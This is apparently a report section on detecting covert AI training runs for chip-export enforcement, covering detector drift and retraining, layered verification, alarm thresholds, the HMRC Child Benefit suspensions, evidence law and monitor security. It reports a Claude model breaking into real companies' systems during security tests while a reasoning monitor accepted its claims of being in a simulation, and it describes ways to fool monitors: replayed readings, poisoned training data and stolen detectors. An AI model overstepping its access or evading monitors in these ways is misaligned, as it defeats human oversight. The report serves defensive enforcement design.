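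Retraining on newly labelled examples restores much of the lost performance. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that updates a detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 87 out of 100 for 2016–17 and 71 for 2018–25. Detectors that used the same kind of data but learned only from 2013 apps scored at most 36 in the later period. A different updating method scored only 21 with the same number of labels, so frequent retraining doesn't guarantee a good result.

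Money-laundering detectors can do poorly after behaviour changes abruptly. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019) covers a period in which an online black market suddenly closed. Every detector did poorly afterwards, including one retrained after each time step with the correct labels. Using the same data, Bhatt and Sharma's *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) found that the illicit share of transactions fell from 14.3 to 5.3 per cent, which changed the best threshold for raising an alarm. Keeping a threshold chosen on older data often nearly doubled or more than doubled the combined loss from misses and false alarms, even though the model still ranked transactions well. An enforcer therefore has to review the threshold as well as the model.

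Some clues become unreliable faster than others. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (2026) tested a laundering detector that used information about the sender's address. It scored 0.96 out of 1 when old and new transactions were mixed, but 0.38 when it was tested on later ones. A detector that used information about the transaction itself still scored 0.81 on the later ones. Software that screens chip buyers may have the same weakness if it relies on known names and addresses, since a smuggler can replace a shell company more easily than a route or a way of paying.

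Covert cryptocurrency mining, in which intruders mine on other people's computers, is the closest parallel to hidden training. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) identified it from a processor's hardware performance counters. According to Rahman and Tajdari, that study predicted that miners could escape detection by slowing down, but would earn less. *CryptoGuard* (2025) tested this kind of evasion with a detector that watches the requests programs make to the operating system. Its score stayed near 98 per cent however much the miners slowed down. Detectors that rely on processor use may do worse against such miners. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that miners can change how they communicate much more easily than they can change the mining algorithm, so detectors that watch the network are easier to evade. A training detector should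 likewise rely on what an evader can't easily change, such as the weight update. None of these studies followed a detector for years, so they don't show how quickly detectors lose accuracy.

The history of malware detection is probably a better guide to how detectors fail than to how fast. A malware author can produce a new variant with almost no effort, whereas someone disguising a training run has to train more slowly for weeks, so new disguises should be rarer. But they may take longer to counter, because an enforcer of chip rules has very few confirmed cases to learn from, while antivirus companies receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day.

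### The update cycle

To keep a detector current, an enforcer has to repeat the same steps. It collects examples, has an independent team attack the detector, tests the detector on evasion strategies it hasn't seen, and retrains it. The enforcer then checks that the detector still catches the old strategies, deploys it, and watches for drift (a change in the data that makes the detector less accurate).

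Examples for retraining a detector can come from confirmed violations, staged recordings, or the detector's own verdicts. Confirmed violations are the most realistic, but they arrive late and in small numbers. An enforcer can stage hundreds of disguised runs in a week, but only with disguises that somebody has thought of. The detector's own verdicts need no further labelling, and they can work well. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Without updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent in nine months. In a stricter test that allowed one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut misses from 4 to 0.3 per cent.

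That worked because most new jailbreaks resembled older ones, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector. If a violator used a completely new method, the detector would label the violation as lawful and then train on that wrong label. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) warns that such errors can accumulate until the model's own wrong labels corrupt it. If every new example resembles something the detector already catches, the process for collecting examples is probably no longer finding new methods.

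The enforcer's own staff can start attacking the detector immediately, but they tend to share its designers' assumptions. An outside team brings different ideas and has less reason to go easy on the detector. A public contest attracts still more ideas, though it also shows evaders what works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists companies, intelligence agencies and a contest run by the US standards institute NIST as options for this testing. An outside team's contract should tie part of the fee to successful evasion. It should also require the team to train a useful model at a reasonable speed, since evasion that ruins the training proves little. The enforcer should be suspicious if the team reports no success for several rounds, or only variations on one idea.

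An unseen-strategy test then estimates how the detector will do against the next disguise. The tester can leave a single variant or a whole family of related disguises out of training, and leaving out a family makes the test harder and more realistic. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, the detector caught 86 to 100 per cent of cases of the hardest disguise when only the language model was new to it, but 48 to 88 per cent when the disguise was new. *TESSERACT* (2024), a framework for evaluating malware detectors, also requires the test examples to be more recent than the training examples, as they will be in use. The test has become too easy if the detector's scores keep rising but it still misses each new disguise the red team devises.

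The enforcer can retrain detectors on a fixed schedule or wait for signs of drift. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), waiting for drift cut retraining by about 40 per cent and reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. A workload classifier is small and takes little compute to retrain, so that saving matters little here. It makes more sense to retrain on a fixed schedule and whenever someone confirms a new way of disguising a workload.

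The larger danger is fitting the detector too closely to known methods. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the security logs of a large technology company. A complete detection system found 57 to 61 per cent of attacks in the main tests, but only 17 per cent when tested on attack types left out of the tuning. Rahman and Tajdari's retraining, by contrast, improved detection of related disguises. An enforcer can't know in advance whether retraining will help or hurt detection of unseen strategies, so it should compare results on them before and after every retraining and reject any update that does better on known disguises but worse on unseen ones.

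Updating a detector can also make it miss evasions it used to catch. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that up to 3 to 6 per cent of the malware that a detector had caught got past it after an update. Overall accuracy can hide these losses. If an update corrects ten mistakes in 100 cases but lets through five disguises that the detector used to catch, accuracy still rises by five points. *MADAR* (2025) describes attackers who exploit such losses by reusing old malware.

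Ghiani and colleagues roughly halved the problem by penalising the model during training for changing answers that had been right. Enforcers can use a simpler remedy, which is to keep every old example and retrain on all of them, because their collections are small. They still have to decide whether to block any update that makes the detector miss a known disguise, or to accept a few such misses for a large gain elsewhere. Either way, the tester should list each newly missed case, since a growing list is a warning even when accuracy improves.

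A new version of a detector can replace the old one at once or run beside it for a trial period without raising alarms. The trial exposes faults but delays the response. In the example at the start of this section, a one-month trial would lengthen a one-month response to two months and lower the average detection rate from 90 to 82 per cent. If the enforcer lets either version raise an alarm during the trial, it keeps most of the benefit of switching at once but gets more false alarms. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for catching fraudulent bank deposits, recommends human approval before retraining and a record of which version produced each score. An enforcer would need such a record if a company contested an old alarm. If the alarm rate jumps on the day of the change, someone should find out why before inspectors act on the new alarms.

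Drift is hardest to detect when violations are rare. An automatic monitor can compare today's readings with last year's without knowing which jobs were lawful, but a few disguised jobs among thousands of ordinary ones hardly change the overall pattern. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026), a monitor of this kind missed the closure of the black market in the Bitcoin data. Random inspections of sites the detector cleared are more reliable, though slower and more expensive. The enforcer can also have a cooperating data centre run disguised training without telling the analysts, to see whether they notice. Without such checks, a long period without alerts could mean either that everyone is obeying the law or that the detector has stopped working.

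### Whether AI agents can shorten the cycle

Much of this work is programming, which AI agents now do well. Recording the runs is relatively quick, and Rahman and Tajdari recorded all of theirs in less than three days of machine time. An agent could write a new disguise, run it on a real chip, record whether the detector flagged the job and whether the model learned, and try again. Both results are easy to check. After one night, the enforcer could have a new set of labelled disguises and a retrained detector to test.

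The public evidence for this is indirect, and Canale's results suggest that giving agents the less checkable work is risky. Language models reviewing alerts removed 90 per cent of the false ones but also dismissed 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks. They dismissed more when attackers planted innocent explanations in the logs. If an enforcer used such verdicts as training labels, the detector would learn to ignore the violations the models had dismissed.

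Automated retraining did not fix this. Canale trained a small model further by reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program could calculate. The model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack before this training, and between 43 and 86 per cent afterwards in all six attempts. Results improved when a fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to human analysts. The language model then dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge in three simulations, but it dismissed four in three further simulations.

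Evaders can use the same agents. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services and change the code until no scanner flags it. An agent could repeat that process thousands of times if it had a copy of the detector or could query it freely. Without that access, an evader would have to guess how the detector works and might not learn of a mistake until an inspector raised it.

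In the response-time formula, only the ratio of r to T matters. If agents made both sides three times as fast, new methods would appear every two months, the enforcer would respond in one, and the average would still be 74 per cent. If approvals and procurement kept the response at two months, the average would be 50 per cent. Agents will therefore help the enforcer only if the human steps get faster too. *Trident* notes that expert labelling is costly and slow. Waiting six weeks for an official to sign off an update delays it as much as six extra weeks of programming.

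### Layers that fail separately

An enforcer can also reduce the damage from each gap by not relying on one detector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems, and suppliers that the inspector may not trust |
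| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work and compare the total with power readings | Inspectors probably need separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
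| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Outsiders find the evidence hard to check |

Each complete layer would have to confirm that developers describe their declared work accurately, confirm that this work follows the rules, find undeclared work at known sites, and find undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because the images are less robust. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. It will probably remain possible to circumvent the three technical layers until researchers solve several open problems.

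Whether detectors fail independently matters more than how many there are. If a disguise has a 50% chance of escaping any one detector, it would escape two independent detectors only 25% of the time. But it would still escape five detectors half the time if they all read the same power signal and failed together. The failures of chip counters and external power probes are partly correlated, since the same kind of LoRA disguise was the hardest for both to detect.

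Detectors that use different inputs can also become outdated at the same time. Kamol and colleagues trained three malware classifiers on apps from 2013, one using code features, one using behaviour and one using structure. Agreement between the classifiers fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Combining the three kinds of data raised one model's F1 score for 2018–25 from 36 to 48, but the same model had scored 93 on apps from 2014. An enforcer can use falling agreement as a sign of drift, but combining outdated detectors is a poor substitute for keeping one up to date.

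A detection layer that doesn't depend on how the training looks is more valuable. If whistleblowers independently exposed half of all hidden runs, combined detection would be 75 per cent during a gap and 99 per cent the rest of the time. With a three-month response, the average would rise from 74 to 87 per cent, nearly as large a gain as cutting the response time to one month.

Extra layers help only if they cover the evader's best option. If an enforcer catches 95 per cent of hidden runs at known sites but only 30 per cent at undeclared ones, a sensible evader will use an undeclared site. Catching 99 per cent at known sites would not change that. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a whole system by its weakest part. They note two exceptions: the weakest part may be too expensive for the evader to exploit, and an evader may combine small violations of several kinds.

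### How much to publish

Rahman and Tajdari's detector and Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings are public, so outside researchers can find faults that the designers missed. A company facing a fine also has a better reason to accept evidence that independent experts have tested. But access can help evaders too, as the malware developers in *Trident* show. They needed only the scanners' verdicts, not their code, so keeping a detector secret protects very little if anyone can query it.

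The response-time formula gives a way to compare the two policies. If secrecy limits new methods to one a year, but the enforcer takes three months to counter each one without outside help, the average detection rate is 86 per cent. The average is the same if publication leads to a new method every four months, but outside researchers help the enforcer respond within a month. The choice therefore depends on whether publication speeds up the enforcer more than it speeds up evaders, and nobody has measured either effect for workload classifiers. A single leak or theft can also end secrecy without the enforcer knowing.

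A mix of openness and secrecy seems best for now. The enforcer could publish its method, test procedure and results on unseen evasion strategies, including its worst results. It would give vetted red teams full access to the detector but restrict who else can see or query the exact version in use. Baker and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for tests of a developer's models. A developer that can see the tests can cheat on them more easily, but one that can't may fear that they will extract its secrets. It can limit that risk by ensuring that little more than a pass or fail result leaves the system.

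Sharing measurements is easier to justify than sharing detectors. Haque and colleagues could measure 12 years of detector ageing because a public archive, AndroZoo, had kept Android apps with their dates. The recordings from the two training-detection studies cover only a single period. If public computing centres added labelled recordings every few months, researchers could train a detector on one year's work and test it on the next, which would show enforcers how often to retrain. Recordings of lawful work would give evaders little help, since evaders can make their own. New disguises found by the red team should go only to vetted testers until the enforcer has deployed a detector that catches them.

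## Setting alarm levels and acting on an alarm

Even an up-to-date detector produces only a score. An enforcer has to decide which scores should raise an alarm and how to respond to each alarm, and both decisions depend on how rare violations are.

### Two violators among 2,000 sites

Suppose 2,000 sites have told a regulator that they run only inference, but two of them are secretly training models. The first detector in the table has the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured with chip counters. The second has the error rates that Kimpson and colleagues report for their power tracker against the disguise that was hardest to detect.

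| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 3.06% | 2 | 61 | 1 in 32 |
| 87% | 0.1% | 1.7 | 2 | Just under half |

The first pair of rates comes from 30-second windows on real chips and the second from day-long runs in a simulation, so the comparison doesn't show that the second tool is better. The calculation only illustrates that when violators are this rare, false alarms create nearly all the work.

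The unit of measurement also determines how many alarms people have to read. If software raised an alarm for every flagged 30-second window on one chip per site, the 1,998 honest sites would produce about 176,000 false alarms a day, or about 400 for every BIS employee. Software therefore has to combine many windows before it alerts anyone.

Kimpson and colleagues' test already does this by keeping a running product of the evidence from five-minute recordings. But when a site isn't being used for training, the product typically shrinks by a factor of about 10^24 a day, so after a month without training, the test would need more than a day and a half to detect that training had begun.

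An enforcer could instead restart the test every morning. The 0.1 per cent limit on false alarms would then apply to each day separately, which allows up to two false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. Raising the alarm level from 1,000 to 365,000 would bring the total back to two a year. This would hardly delay the detection of undisguised training, because each recording can multiply the product by up to 35. The earliest possible alarm would come after 20 minutes instead of 10. Disguised training adds less evidence per recording, so it would take longer to reach the higher level.

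### What a second alarm adds

Each alarm changes the odds that a site is training, in the same way that a matching telephone number changes the odds that two company records belong together:

odds after = odds before × detection rate / false-alarm rate

For the first detector, each alarm multiplies the odds of training by 98.9 / 3.06, or about 32. The odds start at roughly 1 to 1,000. One alarm raises them to 1 to 31, a second makes them about even, and a third raises them to about 34 to 1.

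This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but an honest site that sets off the detector one day is often much more likely than other honest sites to set it off the next day. Servers that only process prompts, one of the lawful loads that Kimpson and colleagues warn about, will repeat the same work and set off the detector again.

Suppose 30 of the 61 false alarms have a lasting cause like this. A second test clears all but about one of the other 31 sites, but the 30 remain on the list with the two violators, and more tests would not clear those 30 sites.

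One remedy is to set the alarm level separately for each site, using recordings from a period when the site did no training. Someone has to confirm that it did none, because if the operator trained secretly from the first day, the site's normal pattern would include training.

Checking with a different instrument can help more than repeating the same test. If a current probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest sites, regardless of what had set off the first detector, it would clear all but one or two of the 30. The probe also doesn't rely on the chip's counters, which an operator could falsify the same way both times.

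### Choosing the alarm level

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that training is taking place, and users can change the level that triggers an alarm without retraining the classifier. They expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low level and accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to choose a higher one to avoid bothering customers.

Anyone using a classifier's probability should adjust it for how likely training already was at that site. If half of the examples the classifier learned from were training runs, a score of 90 per cent multiplies the odds of training by nine. At a site where those odds started at 1 to 1,000, the chance of training is then still below 1 per cent.

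The right level also depends on what the enforcer will do next. A step is worth taking when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the site is breaking the rules, L is the harm that the step would prevent if so, and C is the cost of the step, including the cost to the operator. The figures below are invented and assume that stopping a hidden run prevents $100 million of harm:

| Step | Cost | Lowest probability that justifies it |
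|---|---|---|
| A written question | $10,000 | 0.01% |
| An inspection | $200,000 | 0.2% |
| Shutting down 32,000 chips for a week, at $2 per chip per hour | $11 million | 11% |

One alarm from the first detector gives a probability of about 3 per cent, which is enough to justify a question or an inspection but not a shutdown. Two independent alarms give about 50 per cent, which is enough to justify all three. An enforcer therefore needs a separate alarm level for each step. Some levels may have to be higher than the formula gives, because BIS's few officials abroad could not visit 63 sites in a week.

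### A graded response

The enforcer can begin with steps that barely burden an honest operator, and take harsher steps as the evidence gets stronger. The first four rows of this table are one possible design. The last two rows use the usual standards of proof in American civil and criminal cases.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | How the operator can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | One alarm | Software, under a written rule | No need, since it costs the operator nothing |
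| Question to the operator | Repeated alarms that no known lawful job explains | An analyst | Send job records, or run the job again while the analyst watches the readings |
| Second kind of measurement | No answer, or one that doesn't fit the readings | A senior analyst | Ask for another instrument or an independent expert |
| Inspection | Two kinds of measurement agree, or one agrees with business records | A senior official, and a judge if the law requires a warrant | Accompany the inspectors and record objections |
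| Licence action or civil penalty | A violation is more likely than not | Officials who did not run the investigation | See the evidence, reply to it and appeal |
| Prosecution | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Prosecutors bring the case and a court decides it | Defence at trial, then appeal |

An operator that is hiding something can delete records while the enforcer waits for its reply. The enforcer should therefore secure the stored meter readings and order the operator to keep its job logs before asking it anything. If the recheck takes a day, the reply a week, the second measurement a week and the inspection two weeks to arrange, the first four steps take about a month, so a three-month training run would still be under way.

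Even a correct alarm shows only that a site is training, which is usually legal. For a case under California's law, investigators would also have to show that the model's total training compute had passed 10^26 operations. The remote-access rule depends on the customer's ownership and capacity, so a training alarm would mainly help rebut a claim that the chips were running an exempt recommender system.

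BIS can also act on much less evidence than the table suggests. The export regulations let it suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and the company's appeal goes to the official who heads the bureau. If a violation seems imminent, BIS can block a company's exports for up to 180 days before any hearing. These powers are useful against a smuggler with a shipment at the airport, but it would be dangerous for officials to use them after a single alarm with a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

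### The Child Benefit suspensions

In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), took a harsh step first and checked afterwards. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants who move abroad often lose their right to it. To find them, the Home Office matched claimants against international travel records and flagged those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. This was a simple comparison of records, with no machine learning, but the flags posed the same problem as a detector's alarms. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares a careful pilot with the larger scheme that followed:

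| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Check of UK payroll records | Before HMRC contacted anyone | After it had stopped payments |
| Period of travel data | 12 months | 5 years |
| Investigated matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Investigated matches that proved eligible or that the payroll check removed | 46% | 59% |

In both the pilot and the rollout, HMRC stopped a claimant's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and then asked for proof of residence. During the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll data for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain, which removed 12 per cent of the matches. Those staff were not available in time for the rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Nobody planned the change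 from 12 months of travel data to five years, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

The data also had a lasting flaw. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border from the Republic of Ireland looked as if they had never returned, and searching the same records again would have flagged them again.

More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud* reports that 63 per cent of the parents targeted, about 15,000 people, were targeted wrongly, four times the 3,673 HMRC first disclosed. The counts may differ in how they treat claimants cleared by the payroll check.

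HMRC's flags were about 12 times as likely to be right as a single alarm from the first detector in the example above. The harm came mainly from stopping payments before anyone had checked the flags. The 38 per cent figure may also overstate how often the flags were right, because HMRC's procedure was to end the payments of people who did not reply. Some of the "ineligible" claimants may have missed the letter or given up on its 14 pages and more than 70 questions. An enforcer of chip rules who counted failures to reply as violations would overstate a detector's accuracy in the same way, and would add wrong labels to its training data.

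HMRC estimates that the rollout still saved £60 million, and the National Audit Office urged HMRC to keep trying new methods. When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it restored the early payroll check and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before stopping any payments. It also limited new cases to 50 a week at first, and later to 100.

### People who review alerts

A limit on new cases protects innocent people because hurried reviewers check less. If each of the 63 alarms in the example took an analyst two days, one analyst would need about six months to clear them. A bureau with less time has to raise the alarm level, hire people, or let the software close some cases. The most useful check may also need the scarcest people, as the example of HMRC's temporary staff shows. The National Audit Office now wants HMRC to reassess a scheme's risks whenever it can't get the staff it planned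 for.

Reviewers can also trust a machine too much or too little, and ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal either fault. An analyst who dismissed all 63 alarms without reading them would be right 97 per cent of the time but would miss both violators. Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. Canale's language models dismissed real attacks along with the false alerts.

The enforcer can also use the staged training runs that test a detector to test its reviewers, by mixing in harmless jobs with a similar rhythm and counting how many of each a reviewer identifies correctly. Reviewers could also write down their assessment of a site's records before they see the detector's score, so that they don't simply defer to it.

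Regulators should also measure how false alarms harm innocent operators. HMRC tracked how much fraud it had stopped, but it could not tell auditors how long eligible families had waited, on average, for their payments to resume. For a data centre, the equivalent would be the number of days between a false alarm and a written all-clear.

### When a score counts as evidence

Most of the steps before a trial don't require evidence that a court would accept. An analyst can send a question based on a score alone, and judges often grant search warrants on information that a jury would never hear. The administrative law judges who hear BIS cases don't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence either. They can consider any relevant material and decide how much weight to give it.

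Federal criminal trials are stricter. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side presenting an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court and is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, says the same tests apply when an expert uses an AI system to reach a conclusion.

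An expert who relied on Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could cite published error rates. But the defence could point out that the tests did not include a chatbot serving many users at once, and could ask whether the version that raised the alarm was the one tested. Testimony based on the power tracker would be easier to challenge, because all of the tracker's detection results come from simulated buildings. A judge could reasonably exclude that testimony until someone has tried the tracker on real buildings.

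Jurors can misinterpret even an admissible score. A prosecutor might truthfully say that the second detector wrongly flags only one honest site in a thousand. Jurors could take this to mean that the defendant is 99.9 per cent likely to be guilty, when the probability based on the alarm alone is just under half. The expert should explain the base rate as well as the error rate.

Rule 702 leaves a gap when nobody testifies as an expert. A technician who, in the committee's words, merely "pressed the button" could present a system's output without knowing how the system works, and the defence can't cross-examine the software. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate such output by describing the process and showing that it gives accurate results. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this confuses whether the output is genuine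 with whether it is reliable.

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close the gap. The latest draft would apply Rule 702's tests to AI output that a party offers without an expert, but would ordinarily still require an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof of reliability, and some commentators suggested that unbiased validation tests should be enough. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

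That rule may never take effect. Some commentators thought it premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee that oversees the drafters sent the rule back for more study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. The drafters then scheduled an October symposium on whether they needed a rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario may move sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules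 on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province expected to have the text of its own civil rules in November.

Prosecutors can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a detector only to decide where to look. If an alarm leads inspectors to job logs, invoices and an engineer willing to testify, that evidence can prove the case without the detector's score.

An operator facing a licence suspension has fewer protections than one facing a trial, so the appeal procedure matters more. The operator needs the readings and the detector's score, version and error rates on similar work to respond to an alarm. An independent expert could examine the detector under a confidentiality order and report to both sides. Someone outside the original investigation should then decide the appeal.

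Compensation would also give the enforcer a reason to choose its alarm levels carefully, because an agency that never has to pay for mistaken shutdowns can easily leave their cost out of its calculation. A mistaken one-week shutdown of 32,000 chips would cost the operator about $11 million. By comparison, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 by April 2026, or about £63 each.

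## Preventing the monitoring from creating new risks

A monitoring programme collects valuable information about companies that have done nothing wrong, and gives officials and software new powers over them. Companies can appeal against a mistaken alarm, but an appeal won't recover a stolen trade secret. The programme also becomes a target, because anyone hiding a training run would like to control the tool used to detect it.

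### Attacks on the monitor

The most direct attack is to feed the detector false readings, such as a recording of last week's inference. The lasting fix is hardware that meets Rahman and Tajdari's three conditions. Until that exists, an enforcer can compare readings that the operator would have to falsify separately. If the power counters on eight chips read 300 watts each but a sealed meter on their cables shows 5,000 watts in total, either the meter is faulty or somebody has altered the counters.

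The enforcer can also tell the operator, at an unpredictable time, to run a short job with a known power pattern, which a recording from last week won't contain. On 32,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, a ten-minute test costs about $11,000. But an operator who is replaying old readings could switch back to genuine ones for the test, so the enforcer still has to rely on the meter for the rest of the month.

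A more patient attacker corrupts the examples that the detector learns from. Suppose an operator donates 200 recordings labeled as inference to a shared archive, but 20 of them contain disguised training. A detector that learns from the archive may then treat training disguised this way as lawful. Testing the detector on other recordings from the same operator would not reliably reveal the fault, because they may be mislabeled in the same way. The enforcer therefore needs to test the detector on recordings it made itself.

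The enforcer can also retrain the detector once for each contributor, leaving out that contributor's recordings, and check whether the detector then catches disguises it used to miss. Workload classifiers are small, so this takes little compute even with 50 contributors, but two contributors working together could defeat the check. An enforcer that refused all outside data would avoid the problem, but it would have few examples of lawful work on large clusters and would probably raise more false alarms.

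Theft of a detector is harder to notice, since a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the best disguise designed with knowledge of the classifier cut detection to 43 per cent. An enforcer should restrict access to the version in use and give each red team a slightly different copy, so that it can trace a leak to its source. If it suspects a theft, it can retrain the detector on new private recordings and change the timing of its measurements. Restricting access also keeps out some researchers who would have found faults.

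Language models that screen buyers can also be misled, because they read documents written by the people under investigation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. It found that one type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because it accepted Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, so the model had probably not written its reasoning to fool anyone, but a front company would write its documents to do so.

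The same assessment suggests a defence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. A screening tool could likewise use one model to extract the owner, address and date from each document in isolation. A second model, with no access to the documents, would compare those facts with records the company did not write. This would cause more false alarms, because neither model would see the letter that innocently explains a change of address.

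### Keeping companies' secrets

The power readings that reveal training can also reveal other information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. The text attacks work on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Which parts are used depends on the text, so someone who can detect them can infer the words.

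An instrument that takes fewer readings per second collects less of this information. Gargiulo and Kulp could still recognise training well with a probe slowed to 38,000 readings a second, but they did not measure how many secrets those readings contained. Using a slower probe is therefore a sensible precaution, but it isn't guaranteed to protect those secrets. Kimpson and colleagues propose a meter that takes two readings a second for a whole building. It should reveal much less, but it can't show which chips are training.

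Another safeguard is to process the readings on site, in a sealed device that reports only a yes-or-no verdict. One verdict every five minutes carries at most 288 bits a day. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so a malicious device would need about 15 million years to leak the weights through its verdicts. An encryption key, however, may have only 256 bits, which would fit into one day's verdicts. With one verdict a day, leaking the key would take more than eight months, so an operator that changed its keys every month could replace each key before it had fully leaked. These limits hold only if the device sends nothing else and reports at fixed times.

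If the device deletes its readings at once, the enforcer can't run an updated detector on them, and the operator can't use them to contest an alarm. The device could instead encrypt the readings and store them on site, with one key held by the operator and another by the enforcer, so neither could open them alone. At 38,000 readings a second and two bytes each, 90 days of readings from one probe would take up about 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

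Both sides would also have to examine the device, since the operator may fear that it leaks secrets and the enforcer may fear that the operator has altered it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends vetting such sensors extensively and limiting oversight to uses of thousands of chips over several months. That limit would spare most universities and small companies, but the enforcer would miss small fine-tuning jobs.

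### What US law lets a cloud provider look for

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but not searches that a company makes for its own reasons. A cloud provider that searches its customers' data mainly to help the government may count as a government agent, and the restrictions then apply to it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) examines when a monitoring law would make a provider a government agent. The Supreme Court has set no clear test for this. Some lower courts ask whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends, and others ask whether the government compelled the search.

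The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but not to look for them. Several appeals courts have held that platforms which chose to scan for them were not government agents. In one case, Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough for the court to reach that conclusion.

Lu thinks a rule BIS proposed in January 2024 would have passed for a similar reason. It would have required cloud providers to report certain large training runs by foreign customers if they knew of them, but not to search for them. A law that made providers examine customers' training data would be more vulnerable, because there is no public sign that the leading providers already do this for business reasons.

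Automated alarms make it less clear when the government needs a warrant. After a private search, the government may look again without one, but only at what the company has already seen. Courts disagree about whether that includes files that software flagged but no employee opened. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits treated the government's viewing of such files as a new search, while the Fifth and Sixth did not. The Sixth Circuit relied on a finding that Google's flagging system was reliable.

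That system matched files against known images. A workload classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of lawful readings is much less certain, so investigators would be wise to get a warrant before opening a flagged customer's data. A provider could have an employee check each flag first, but doing more of the government's work would make the provider look more like the government's agent.

Legal protection also depends on the type of information. Courts give little protection to routine business records that customers share with a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu expects courts to treat usage logs and the amount of computing a customer buys the same way, but to keep protecting encrypted content. Physical measurements could fall into either category, since a building's total power draw resembles a usage record, while a signal detailed enough to reconstruct a user's text resembles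 the text itself. Meters that take readings less often may therefore be easier to defend in court.

Providers might try to get customers' consent to monitoring through their terms of service, but courts disagree about whether customers who accept such terms give up their Fourth Amendment rights. The terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data, and none says that the provider will monitor content for law enforcement.

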